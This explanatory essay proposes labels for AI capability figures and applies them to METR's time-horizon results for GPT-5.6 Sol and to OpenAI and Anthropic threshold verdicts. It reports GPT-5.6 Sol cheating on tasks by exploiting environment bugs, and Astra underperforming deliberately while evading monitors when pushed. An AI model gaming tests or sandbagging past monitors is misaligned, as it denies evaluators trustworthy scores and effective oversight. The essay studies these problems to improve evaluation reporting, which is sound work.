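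Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that VERSIO-AI's three core items would take about 500 characters, or two sentences, in most papers. The other ten items apply only where relevant. They also hope that existing medical reporting standards will absorb the checklist as a small addition, which would be harder if it were long.

These reasons also apply to any proposal that authors label their numbers. The burden would be small, since a label takes only a word or two. Consistency is a more serious concern, because reviewers who accept Jo and Wilson's view that every score presupposes a theory of capability might refuse to call anything measured. An author could also write "measured" beside every figure without thinking. Both risks are smaller if the standard requires authors to answer a factual question, such as whether the number would change if the disputed runs had all failed, or if the analyst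 had used another curve that fits about as well. Two reviewers with the same records should usually agree on the answer, and an author has to do the calculation to give it.

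## A labelled report worked through, and how to check one

An author who labels a number also has to show why the label is right, for example with a table that gives each reported number its own row and lists the data and assumptions behind it.

### A template for reported numbers

The template below combines items from published proposals, mainly the reporting standards by McCaslin et al. and Ghosh et al. Nobody has adopted it as a standard or tested whether two reviewers would fill it in the same way.

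| Field | What to enter | Closest published item |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Direct estimate, identified set, model-conditioned estimate or model-conditioned forecast | None |
| Target quantity | System version, tasks, conditions and scoring rule | Binette and Reiter's estimand; model version and scoring method in STREAM |
| Data used and excluded | Numbers of tasks, families and runs; every exclusion and the reason for it | Numbers of test items and runs in STREAM |
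| Assumptions | Everything the value depends on, from the weakest assumption to the strongest | Molinari's stepwise analysis |
| Sampling interval | The interval, its confidence level and the sources of error it covers | Uncertainty items in STREAM and Evaluation Cards |
| Bounds | The lowest and highest values that missing or disputed outcomes allow | Gao's formula |
| Spread across models | Values from other curves that predict held-out results about as well | Evaluation Cards' item on statistical assumptions |
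| Tested range | The shortest and longest tasks, and how many are close to the reported value | Evaluation Cards' item on when a test becomes too easy |
| Version and corrections | Versions of the suite and method, dates, and later changes | Evaluation Cards' field for whether a benchmark is current or superseded |

The template lists assumptions in order of strength so that a reader who rejects the strongest can still use the wider range that the others support. If an author has nothing to enter in a field, "not published" or "not calculated" is better than an empty cell, because readers could take a missing bound to mean that no runs were in dispute. The template omits STREAM's items on how long evaluators had to interpret their results and whether they disagreed about them, because those items apply to a whole report, not to one number.

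### METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, METR (2026) published *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*. It had tested the OpenAI model on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows.

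METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The table applies the template to these three values and the underlying success rates.

| Field | Success rates | Cheating fails | Cheating discarded | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Not published | 11.3 hours | 71 hours | Over 270 hours |
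| Label | Direct estimate under any one scoring rule | Model-conditioned estimate | Model-conditioned forecast | Model-conditioned forecast |
| Target quantity | Share of runs that succeed at each task length | Task length at which half of runs succeed within the rules | The same length if the system never cheated | Task length at which half of runs succeed by any means |
| Data excluded | Depends on the scoring rule | No cheating attempts | All cheating attempts, which removes several long tasks entirely | No cheating attempts |
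| Assumptions, weakest first | Reviewers identified cheating correctly | Success falls with task length; task lengths are accurate; reviewers identified cheating correctly; the curve is logistic | The same, and cheating attempts would otherwise have gone like the rest; the curve holds beyond 30 hours | Success falls with task length; task lengths are accurate; the logistic curve holds to nine times the longest task |
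| 95% sampling interval | Not published | 5 to 40 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Not published |
| Bounds | Not published | Not calculated | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| Spread across models | Not applicable | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Tested range | Tasks of up to 30 hours | Value inside, top of interval outside | Value outside | Value outside |
| Version | Time Horizon 1.1, June 2026 | Same | Same | Same |

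The success rates are the only measured quantities in the table. METR needed them to fit its curves, but the post gives neither the rates nor the number of cheating attempts, so readers can't calculate bounds. The post also omits the number of runs per task, which METR's tracker gives as six by standard and METR's March reanalysis described as typically eight. OpenAI gave METR access to both the final system and a "railfree" version, and the post doesn't specify which one produced the horizons.

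METR attached a scoring rule to every horizon and stated that none of them was a robust measurement of what the system can do. By early September, METR had not added GPT-5.6 Sol to its tracker. Its policy is to publish a public model's horizon there once it has an estimate it is confident in. Any horizon from METR's November suite would need a separate row.

METR also judged that the system's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement needs a row too, because it combines results that the post doesn't include with an expectation based on a trend.

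A 24-fold difference between horizons can come from a much smaller difference in the share of runs that succeed. If all three curves had a slope of 0.6, like the one for Claude Opus 4.6, they would predict success on 55%, 79% and 89% of eight-hour tasks. The real slopes are probably different, since the scoring rule can change the slope as well as the horizon.

### Why the three horizons are not bounds

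The estimate ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours across the three scoring rules. This range is not an identified set, even for someone who accepts METR's curve.

Counting every disputed run as a failure and then as a success gives worst-case bounds on a success rate, but not on a horizon. Suppose a system attempts 20 one-hour tasks and 20 eight-hour tasks, once each. It succeeds on 17 of the one-hour tasks and 11 of the eight-hour tasks, and two attempts at each length are in dispute. With only two task lengths, METR's curve passes exactly through both success rates, so the horizon is easy to calculate. If the odds of success are a at one hour and b at eight hours, then

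β = ln(a/b) / ln 8 and h = a^(1/β)

where h is in hours.

| Disputed one-hour attempts | Disputed eight-hour attempts | Success rates at one and eight hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Failures | 85% and 55% | 10.5 hours |
| Successes | Successes | 95% and 65% | 13.9 hours |
| Successes | Failures | 95% and 55% | 9.3 hours |
| Failures | Successes | 85% and 65% | 25.4 hours |

Scoring all the disputed attempts the same way gives a range of 10.5 to 13.9 hours, but the full range for this curve is 9.3 to 25.4 hours when outcomes can be mixed. Extra successes on one-hour tasks make the curve steeper, so it falls to 50% at a shorter task length, as in METR's test with Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.6 Sol post gives no results for mixed outcomes, so 11.3 hours may not be the lowest horizon that METR's curve allows.

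The 71-hour value assumes that the disputed attempts would otherwise have gone like the rest, the same doubtful assumption made when dropping disputed runs from a success rate. It is therefore not a compromise between the other two values. Discarding the attempts also left several informative long tasks with no data, so the curve was less constrained where it mattered most. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of the resulting interval lies beyond the longest task in the suite.

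METR could still get a lower bound by assuming only that success falls with task length. If the system passed more than half of its attempts at tasks of eight hours or more, even with cheating counted as failure, then eight hours would be a lower bound, apart from sampling error, no matter how anyone counted the disputed attempts. There might be no upper bound, because the system may pass more than half of its attempts at even the longest tasks when cheating counts as success. To report such a bound, METR would need the success rates by task length.

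### Recount the disputed runs both ways

A checker can start by recalculating each conclusion with all disputed runs counted as failures, then with all of them counted as successes. For a value from a fitted curve, they should also score the disputed runs differently on short and long tasks, as in the example above. A report fails this check if one of its conclusions changes and it mentions only one version of that conclusion.

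Rankings often don't hold when the scoring rule changes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* described the 11.3-hour result as "roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6, but less impressive than Claude Mythos". If cheating counts as success, GPT-5.6 Sol moves far ahead of both. Transformer gave this alternative result straight afterwards, so its readers could see the problem, but someone who repeated only the ranking would leave that result out.

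The ranking is reasonable as a comparison of how often each system succeeds within the rules, because METR normally counts cheating as failure for every system. It is much weaker evidence of which system would do best if none of them cheated. The three systems' sampling intervals also overlap heavily.

The list of disputed runs may be incomplete. A checker with access to the logs can review a random sample of the successes that nobody flagged. If they review 60 and find no cheating, up to about 5% of the unflagged successes could still involve it, at the 95% confidence level. One undetected case on a very long task could matter more than several on short ones, so the checker should also review every success on the longest tasks.

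### Refit with another curve

Someone with the run data can fit a second curve, such as one of the alternatives from METR's March reanalysis, and compare the results. The check fails if the second curve predicts held-out tasks about as well but gives a value outside the report's range.

A value beyond the tested range nearly always depends on which curve is fitted. Suppose the tested tasks take between 1 and 30 hours, and a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 puts the 50% horizon at 270 hours. That curve predicts success on about 97% of one-hour tasks and 79% of 30-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through the same two points stays within half a percentage point of it across the tested range, but reaches 50% at about 198 hours. Evaluators would need tens of thousands of independent attempts within that range to tell the two curves apart.

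A reader without the data can still compare the curve with the observed success rates, if the report gives them for each band of task lengths. If the curve is too low in one band and too high in the next, as it is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it has the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons beside diagnostic plots, including one of each system's estimated success rate at every task length. That plot makes it easier to see whether two systems with very different horizons also have very different success rates.

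### Remove the longest tasks

The next step is to drop the longest tasks, refit the curve and see how far the value moves. In METR's January suite, a checker might remove all 31 tasks of eight hours or more, then refit with only half of them removed. A one-hour horizon should hardly change. If it doubles, it depends too much on results from much longer tasks, when it could be estimated from tasks that take about an hour.

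A 12-hour horizon will always depend on long tasks to some extent, so a large change doesn't make it wrong, but the report should state how many tasks the value depends on. The clearest failure is when the curve no longer reaches 50% anywhere in the tested range, and the report should then replace its estimate with a lower limit or label it as a forecast.

METR came close to running this test with GPT-5.6 Sol, because discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for some long tasks. The top of the interval rose from 40 hours to 11,400, or about five and a half years of full-time work. Some of that increase comes from the change in scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing the tasks, but it does show how little the remaining data constrained the upper end of the curve.

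A similar check is to recalculate the horizon without the tasks whose length nobody measured directly. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks because it had no valid human times for them. If the horizon changes a lot without those tasks, it depends on the experts' estimates as well as on the system's performance.

### Ask what more data would change

The next check is to imagine ten times as many tasks and runs of the same kind, and work out which parts of the uncertainty would shrink. A report fails if it presents the sampling interval as the whole uncertainty, or presents more runs as the way to resolve a question they can't resolve.

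More tasks would narrow GPT-5.6 Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours, but they would not remove the gap between the scoring rules if the system kept cheating at the same rate. METR would learn more by closing the loopholes and testing the system again. It had already done some of this for the January suite by changing or removing tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a system cheats. A retest with new instructions would give useful evidence, but the report would have to list the instructions as part of the target quantity.

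Human completion times need the same scrutiny. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in those times, which widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon of 11.3 hours could then be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours. Timing more tasks in the same way would not correct such an error.

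The direction of the error is also unclear. METR uses only the times of people who finished a task, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR's rough correction for noise in task lengths lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. A checker who tried only one of these corrections could wrongly conclude that the published values were all too low or all too high.

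Doubling times were much more robust to the same test, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the error varied with task length, for instance because METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the necessary data. The analysis is a forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but ErnestScribbler published the code so others can check the figures.

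### Compare the verbs with the labels

People often write summaries from a table of results without seeing the assumptions behind it. The last check is to compare the wording of each claim with its label in the template.

| Label | Wording that fits | Wording that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | The system solved 120 of these 200 tasks | The system can solve 60% of software tasks |
| Identified set | It solved between 60% and 70%, depending on the disputed runs | It solved about 65% |
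| Model-conditioned estimate | A fitted curve puts its 50% horizon at 12 hours | Its measured limit is 12 hours |
| Model-conditioned forecast | The leading horizon would reach 83 hours if the trend since 2023 continued | The leading horizon will reach 83 hours |

The word "between" needs particular care because it can introduce a sampling interval, a pair of bounds or a list of results under different rules. In an earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a 50% horizon "between 75m and 350m", followed by a point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes. Putting the range first makes the uncertainty clear, but the sentence doesn't specify what kind of range it is. In *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, The Decoder wrote that METR's estimate "swings between 11.3 and over 270 hours". That is accurate, but a reader could mistake the two published values for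 the lowest and highest possible.

An invented summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol results shows how several such errors can fit into one sentence:

> METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at between 11 and 270 hours, so the model can complete software projects lasting at least 11 hours.

"Measured" is wrong because METR read the values off fitted curves. "Between" presents the results of different scoring rules as bounds, and "270" leaves out that the highest estimate was above that figure. "At least" doesn't account for the sampling interval, which starts at 5 hours. "Can complete" leaves out the 50% success rate, and "software projects" suggests that the result covers ordinary development work as well as METR's self-contained tasks. The sentence also doesn't mention cheating, so readers can't tell why the range is so wide.

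A corrected version would be:

> On METR's software tasks, a fitted curve puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures (95% sampling interval: 5 to 40 hours). The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards those attempts and to more than 270 hours if they count as successes, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

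A headline can't fit all of this, but it can include the main condition. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) did so without giving a number. A writer with space for only one number could use 11.3 hours, METR's result under its standard scoring rule, as long as they explain in the same sentence how METR treated cheating.

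## Using labelled results to judge a safety threshold

AI developers' safety frameworks list capabilities that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each category of risk, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own thresholds. After testing a new system, the developer has to decide which thresholds the system has reached. A range can be enough to decide this, but an exact figure from a fitted curve may not be.

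### One range and three thresholds

In the 200-task example, the disputed runs left the success rate between 60% and 70%. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any system above a certain rate. If the threshold is 55%, the system has crossed it, even if every disputed run failed. If the threshold is 75%, the system is below it, even if every disputed run succeeded. If the threshold is 65%, the answer depends on how many of the disputed runs succeeded, which can't be determined from the data.

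Those answers apply only to the 200 tasks. For similar tasks in general, the 95% interval ran from 54.3% to 75.3%, which just includes both 55% and 75%. Testing more tasks would soon settle the question for those two thresholds, but it could not be settled for a threshold of 65% until someone resolved the disputed runs.

A value from a fitted curve shows which side of a threshold a system is on only if other reasonable curves and the whole sampling interval are on the same side. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, but it falls to about 8 hours on some other curves, and the sampling interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This is good evidence that the system is above a 4-hour threshold. With a 10-hour threshold, whether the system is above it depends on the curve. With a 40-hour threshold, the system is below it on every curve, but the sampling interval includes horizons above it.

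A forecast can help a developer decide when to test again and when to have safeguards ready, but it can't show that an existing system has crossed a threshold. All three trend projections for February 2027 (43, 83 and 209 hours) are above 40 hours, so a developer with a 40-hour threshold would have reason to prepare safeguards before then.

### Choosing when the question is open

Under a precautionary rule, the developer treats the system as having crossed the threshold unless the evidence shows that it hasn't. With a threshold of 65%, the upper bound of 70% requires safeguards. The developer gains nothing by leaving runs unresolved, because each one raises the upper bound. However, the rule does not account for the downsides of the safeguards.

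Manski often uses a different rule, minimax regret, for decisions where the data give only a range. Regret is the loss from a decision minus the smallest loss the developer could have had by knowing the truth. The developer works out the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option where it is smallest.

The losses below are invented and on an arbitrary scale. Using safeguards causes a loss of 10, through delays and blocked legitimate work, and prevents all the harm. Releasing a system that is above the threshold without safeguards causes a loss of 100.

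| Decision | Loss if the rate is below 65% | Loss if the rate is 65% or higher | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Release without them | 0 | 100 | 90 |

If the rate is 65% or higher, the best decision has a loss of 10, so releasing without safeguards has a regret of 90. If the rate is lower, the best decision has no loss, so adding safeguards has a regret of 10. Minimax regret therefore favours safeguards, as the precautionary rule does.

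The two rules give different results when safeguards are expensive. If safeguards cost 60, the largest regret is 60 for adding them and 40 for releasing without them, so minimax regret favours releasing without them. The precautionary rule still requires them. With losses of this form, minimax regret favours safeguards only if they cost less than half the harm they would prevent.

Developers could instead estimate the probability that the system is above the threshold and minimise the expected loss. If safeguards count as a loss of 10, they should add them when that probability is above 10%. But the range from 60% to 70% doesn't give that probability, so estimating it requires another assumption.

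Minimax regret can also favour giving only some users the version without safeguards. If the developer gives it to a tenth of users, and harm is proportional to the number who have it, the largest regret falls from 10 to 9. Manski has made similar arguments for dividing patients between two medical treatments. It is doubtful that harm is proportional for weapons or cyberattacks, where one malicious user may be enough to cause it. A better reason for limited access is that the developer can choose the users.

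### Treating GPT-6 Astra as High in biology

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains real examples of all three cases. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Astra refused some questions, so OpenAI also calculated each score with refusals counted as successes.

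| Test | Questions | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Ignoring sampling error, Astra is above the threshold on the virology test and TroubleshootingBench and below it on ProtocolQA, however refusals are counted. The tacit-knowledge result depends on how they are counted. OpenAI used the higher score and reported that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. Counting refusals as failures would have reduced that to two.

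A modest assumption, that the questions Astra refused were not much harder for it than the others, would also settle the open case. Astra refused, or answered only partially for safety reasons, about 27% of the tacit-knowledge questions. It would have needed to get about 63% of those right to reach 80% overall. It got 86% of the others right, so under this assumption it would have passed.

These ranges cover only the uncertainty from refusals. OpenAI cautions that better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal capabilities its tests missed. The thresholds are uncertain too, because three of the four are based on small samples of experts. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores from 12 people with PhDs. Even if the 12 were a random sample of such experts, there would be a 7% chance that they all scored below the true 80th percentile.

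OpenAI chose these tests because it hypothesises that laboratory skills are one of the main obstacles for novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a bottleneck assessment. The developer has evidence that the risk is low if an important obstacle remains. If the model can overcome the obstacles, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or test further. High scores alone don't show that a novice could complete all the other steps, and OpenAI notes that further laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion. It therefore calls its decision to treat Astra as High precautionary. In August, OpenAI had also said it was "treating" an updated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology and cybersecurity.

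The Critical level in biology covers helping experts develop novel threats and working without human intervention. To assess it, OpenAI used a version of Astra trained not to refuse. This provided the missing data, whereas asking the ordinary version more questions would have produced more refusals. Neither version reached the threshold on any of the four current tests. Astra came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On two other prediction tests, it scored at most 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 and at most 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75.

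The scores are direct estimates, but OpenAI set the cut-offs by judgement and calls them preliminary. It based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. "Not Critical" therefore means that Astra scored below preliminary cut-offs on tasks chosen as proxies for the dangerous capability.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI first commented on Astra's cyber capabilities before the model's release, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

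The announcement cited preliminary evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores, so readers could only take it as a judgement. "Cannot rule out" means that the range of plausible capabilities includes the threshold, not that the system has probably crossed it. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, in line with the precautionary rule. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.

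On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It published several kinds of evidence then and in the system card two days later:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine used by the Chrome browser. Each flaw counts as fully exploited if any of five attempts succeeds. OpenAI thinks Astra's exposure to these flaws in training may have inflated the score.
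- On a newer set of 20 flaws, disclosed after the model's training data ended, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In tests that experts supervised without giving technical help, Astra developed a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

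These successes are direct observations, and they establish that Astra can compromise at least one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to use judgement to generalise from the systems it had tested.

An outside evaluation by the security company Irregular gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. If those seven were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%. Irregular also tested Astra without access to the public internet, whereas in OpenAI's tests it had web access and could run up to 64 additional agents. Irregular's results are a reason to doubt that Astra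 can defeat most hardened systems, but they don't contradict the attacks that OpenAI observed.

### Anthropic's verdict by comparison

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, a threshold for capabilities related to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The main reason given in the executive summary is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

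In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, evaluators compare a new model with an older one. They can measure the difference between the two, but the conclusion about risk is only as reliable as the verdict on the older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports Anthropic's judgement, made with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. Anthropic had also found the decision much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 in June than for earlier models.

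Small differences can also add up. If each of five new models scores 3 points higher than the last, every comparison looks reassuring, but the fifth model scores 15 points higher than the one that received the original verdict. Developers can catch this by also comparing each new model with that original one.

The threshold's wording can also change between models. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 once referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording requires that a model can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems more demanding. A report that compares verdicts from before and after the change should therefore give both versions.

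Anthropic also says that its internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the speed-up in Anthropic's capability index doesn't show whether this threshold has been met, because the range includes 2 and because other causes, such as more computing power, could also have made the index rise faster.

### Tests that can show a capability is absent

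A benchmark can help rule out a capability if a system fails tasks that the capability requires. Once systems solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark gives only a lower bound on their ability. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, argued that evaluators were running out of benchmarks hard enough to rule anything out. The researcher expected that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the best systems.

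One reason is that METR would have to pay specialists for 3,200 hours of work to get two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which the researcher estimated would cost well over a million dollars. AI systems might also master the tasks before METR finished making them.

Some developers have already turned to judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests Anthropic had used to rule out the next safety level in AI research. Anthropic then relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers, who said the model could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. A larger survey of the same staff would reduce sampling error but wouldn't satisfy outsiders who distrust a company's survey of its own employees. The blogger Zvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that tests of autonomy had become too easy and that Anthropic was going on "vibes". According to *Section 2*, a summary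 of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's February 2026 policy also puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

OpenAI's results support the argument for cybersecurity but not yet for biology. The company dropped two older cyber tests because models had mastered them, and Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench. In biology, OpenAI replaced two tests of the Critical level because their design was flawed, although Astra had scored only 0% and 11% on them. The three replacements use unpublished laboratory results, which can't have been in the models' training data, and Astra scored well below the cut-offs on all of them.

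A low score is also weaker evidence if the system could be underperforming deliberately. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without detection when pushed to evade its monitors. OpenAI has mainly seen such evasion when it told the model to attempt it, so this doesn't show that Astra underperformed deliberately in the biology tests. But evaluators can no longer assume that a monitor would have detected it.

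Developers have several replacements for benchmarks. Uplift studies compare how well people complete a task with and without AI. The Frontier Model Forum describes a stronger version in which novices attempt a simulation of several steps in a real threat. This gives more direct evidence than a bottleneck test, but such studies can take months. Developers can also bring in outside assessors, as OpenAI did with Irregular and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 and noted how much the verdict depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 introduced since May.

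When no test can show that a capability is absent, a developer can add safeguards as a precaution. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons covered by its third safety level, so it released the model with that level's safeguards. But if developers do this whenever their tests become too easy, the label "High" or "Critical" will increasingly reflect a lack of good tests rather than what a system can do.

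### Do decision-makers need a single number?

To make a threshold decision, executives and officials need to know whether the system is above the threshold, below it, or possibly either. They don't need an exact success rate. Because they have little time, some evaluators may expect them to skip the labels and remember one figure, but readers can't tell from a single figure which of the three cases applies.

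Another worry is that admitting uncertainty makes readers distrust a report. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) describes five experiments that tested this with 5,780 participants, including a replication with a national sample and a field experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming, with the uncertainty either left out, given in numbers or described in words. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was described in words. This suggests that a numerical range is less likely to reduce trust than a vague phrase such as "there is some uncertainty".

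Those experiments measured trust but not decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) measured both in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. Participants acted as the manager of a road maintenance company and decided whether to pay for salt or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Across three experiments, people who saw the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a single temperature. Advice on whether to salt the roads didn't improve decisions by itself, but people did best when they saw both the advice and the uncertainty.

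A capability rating such as "Critical" resembles that advice, so the finding supports printing the rating and the range together. The comparison is imperfect because the participants knew the consequences of each mistake and got feedback on many decisions. A developer deciding whether to release a model has neither advantage and also has a commercial interest in the answer.

Readers may also mistake one kind of range for another. In *At Home on the Range?* (2015), Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory found that people differed widely in how likely they thought the different values in a range were. Adding a best estimate made people more likely to assume that values near the middle were the most probable. That assumption can be reasonable for a sampling interval, but worst-case bounds give no reason to favour the middle. Evaluators should therefore report those bounds without a midpoint.

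None of these experiments involved AI reports or tested whether readers could tell bounds from a sampling interval. They are some evidence that people can use information about uncertainty, but they don't show that the four labels would improve decisions about AI systems. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same results with and without labels and asking them whether each system had crossed a threshold.
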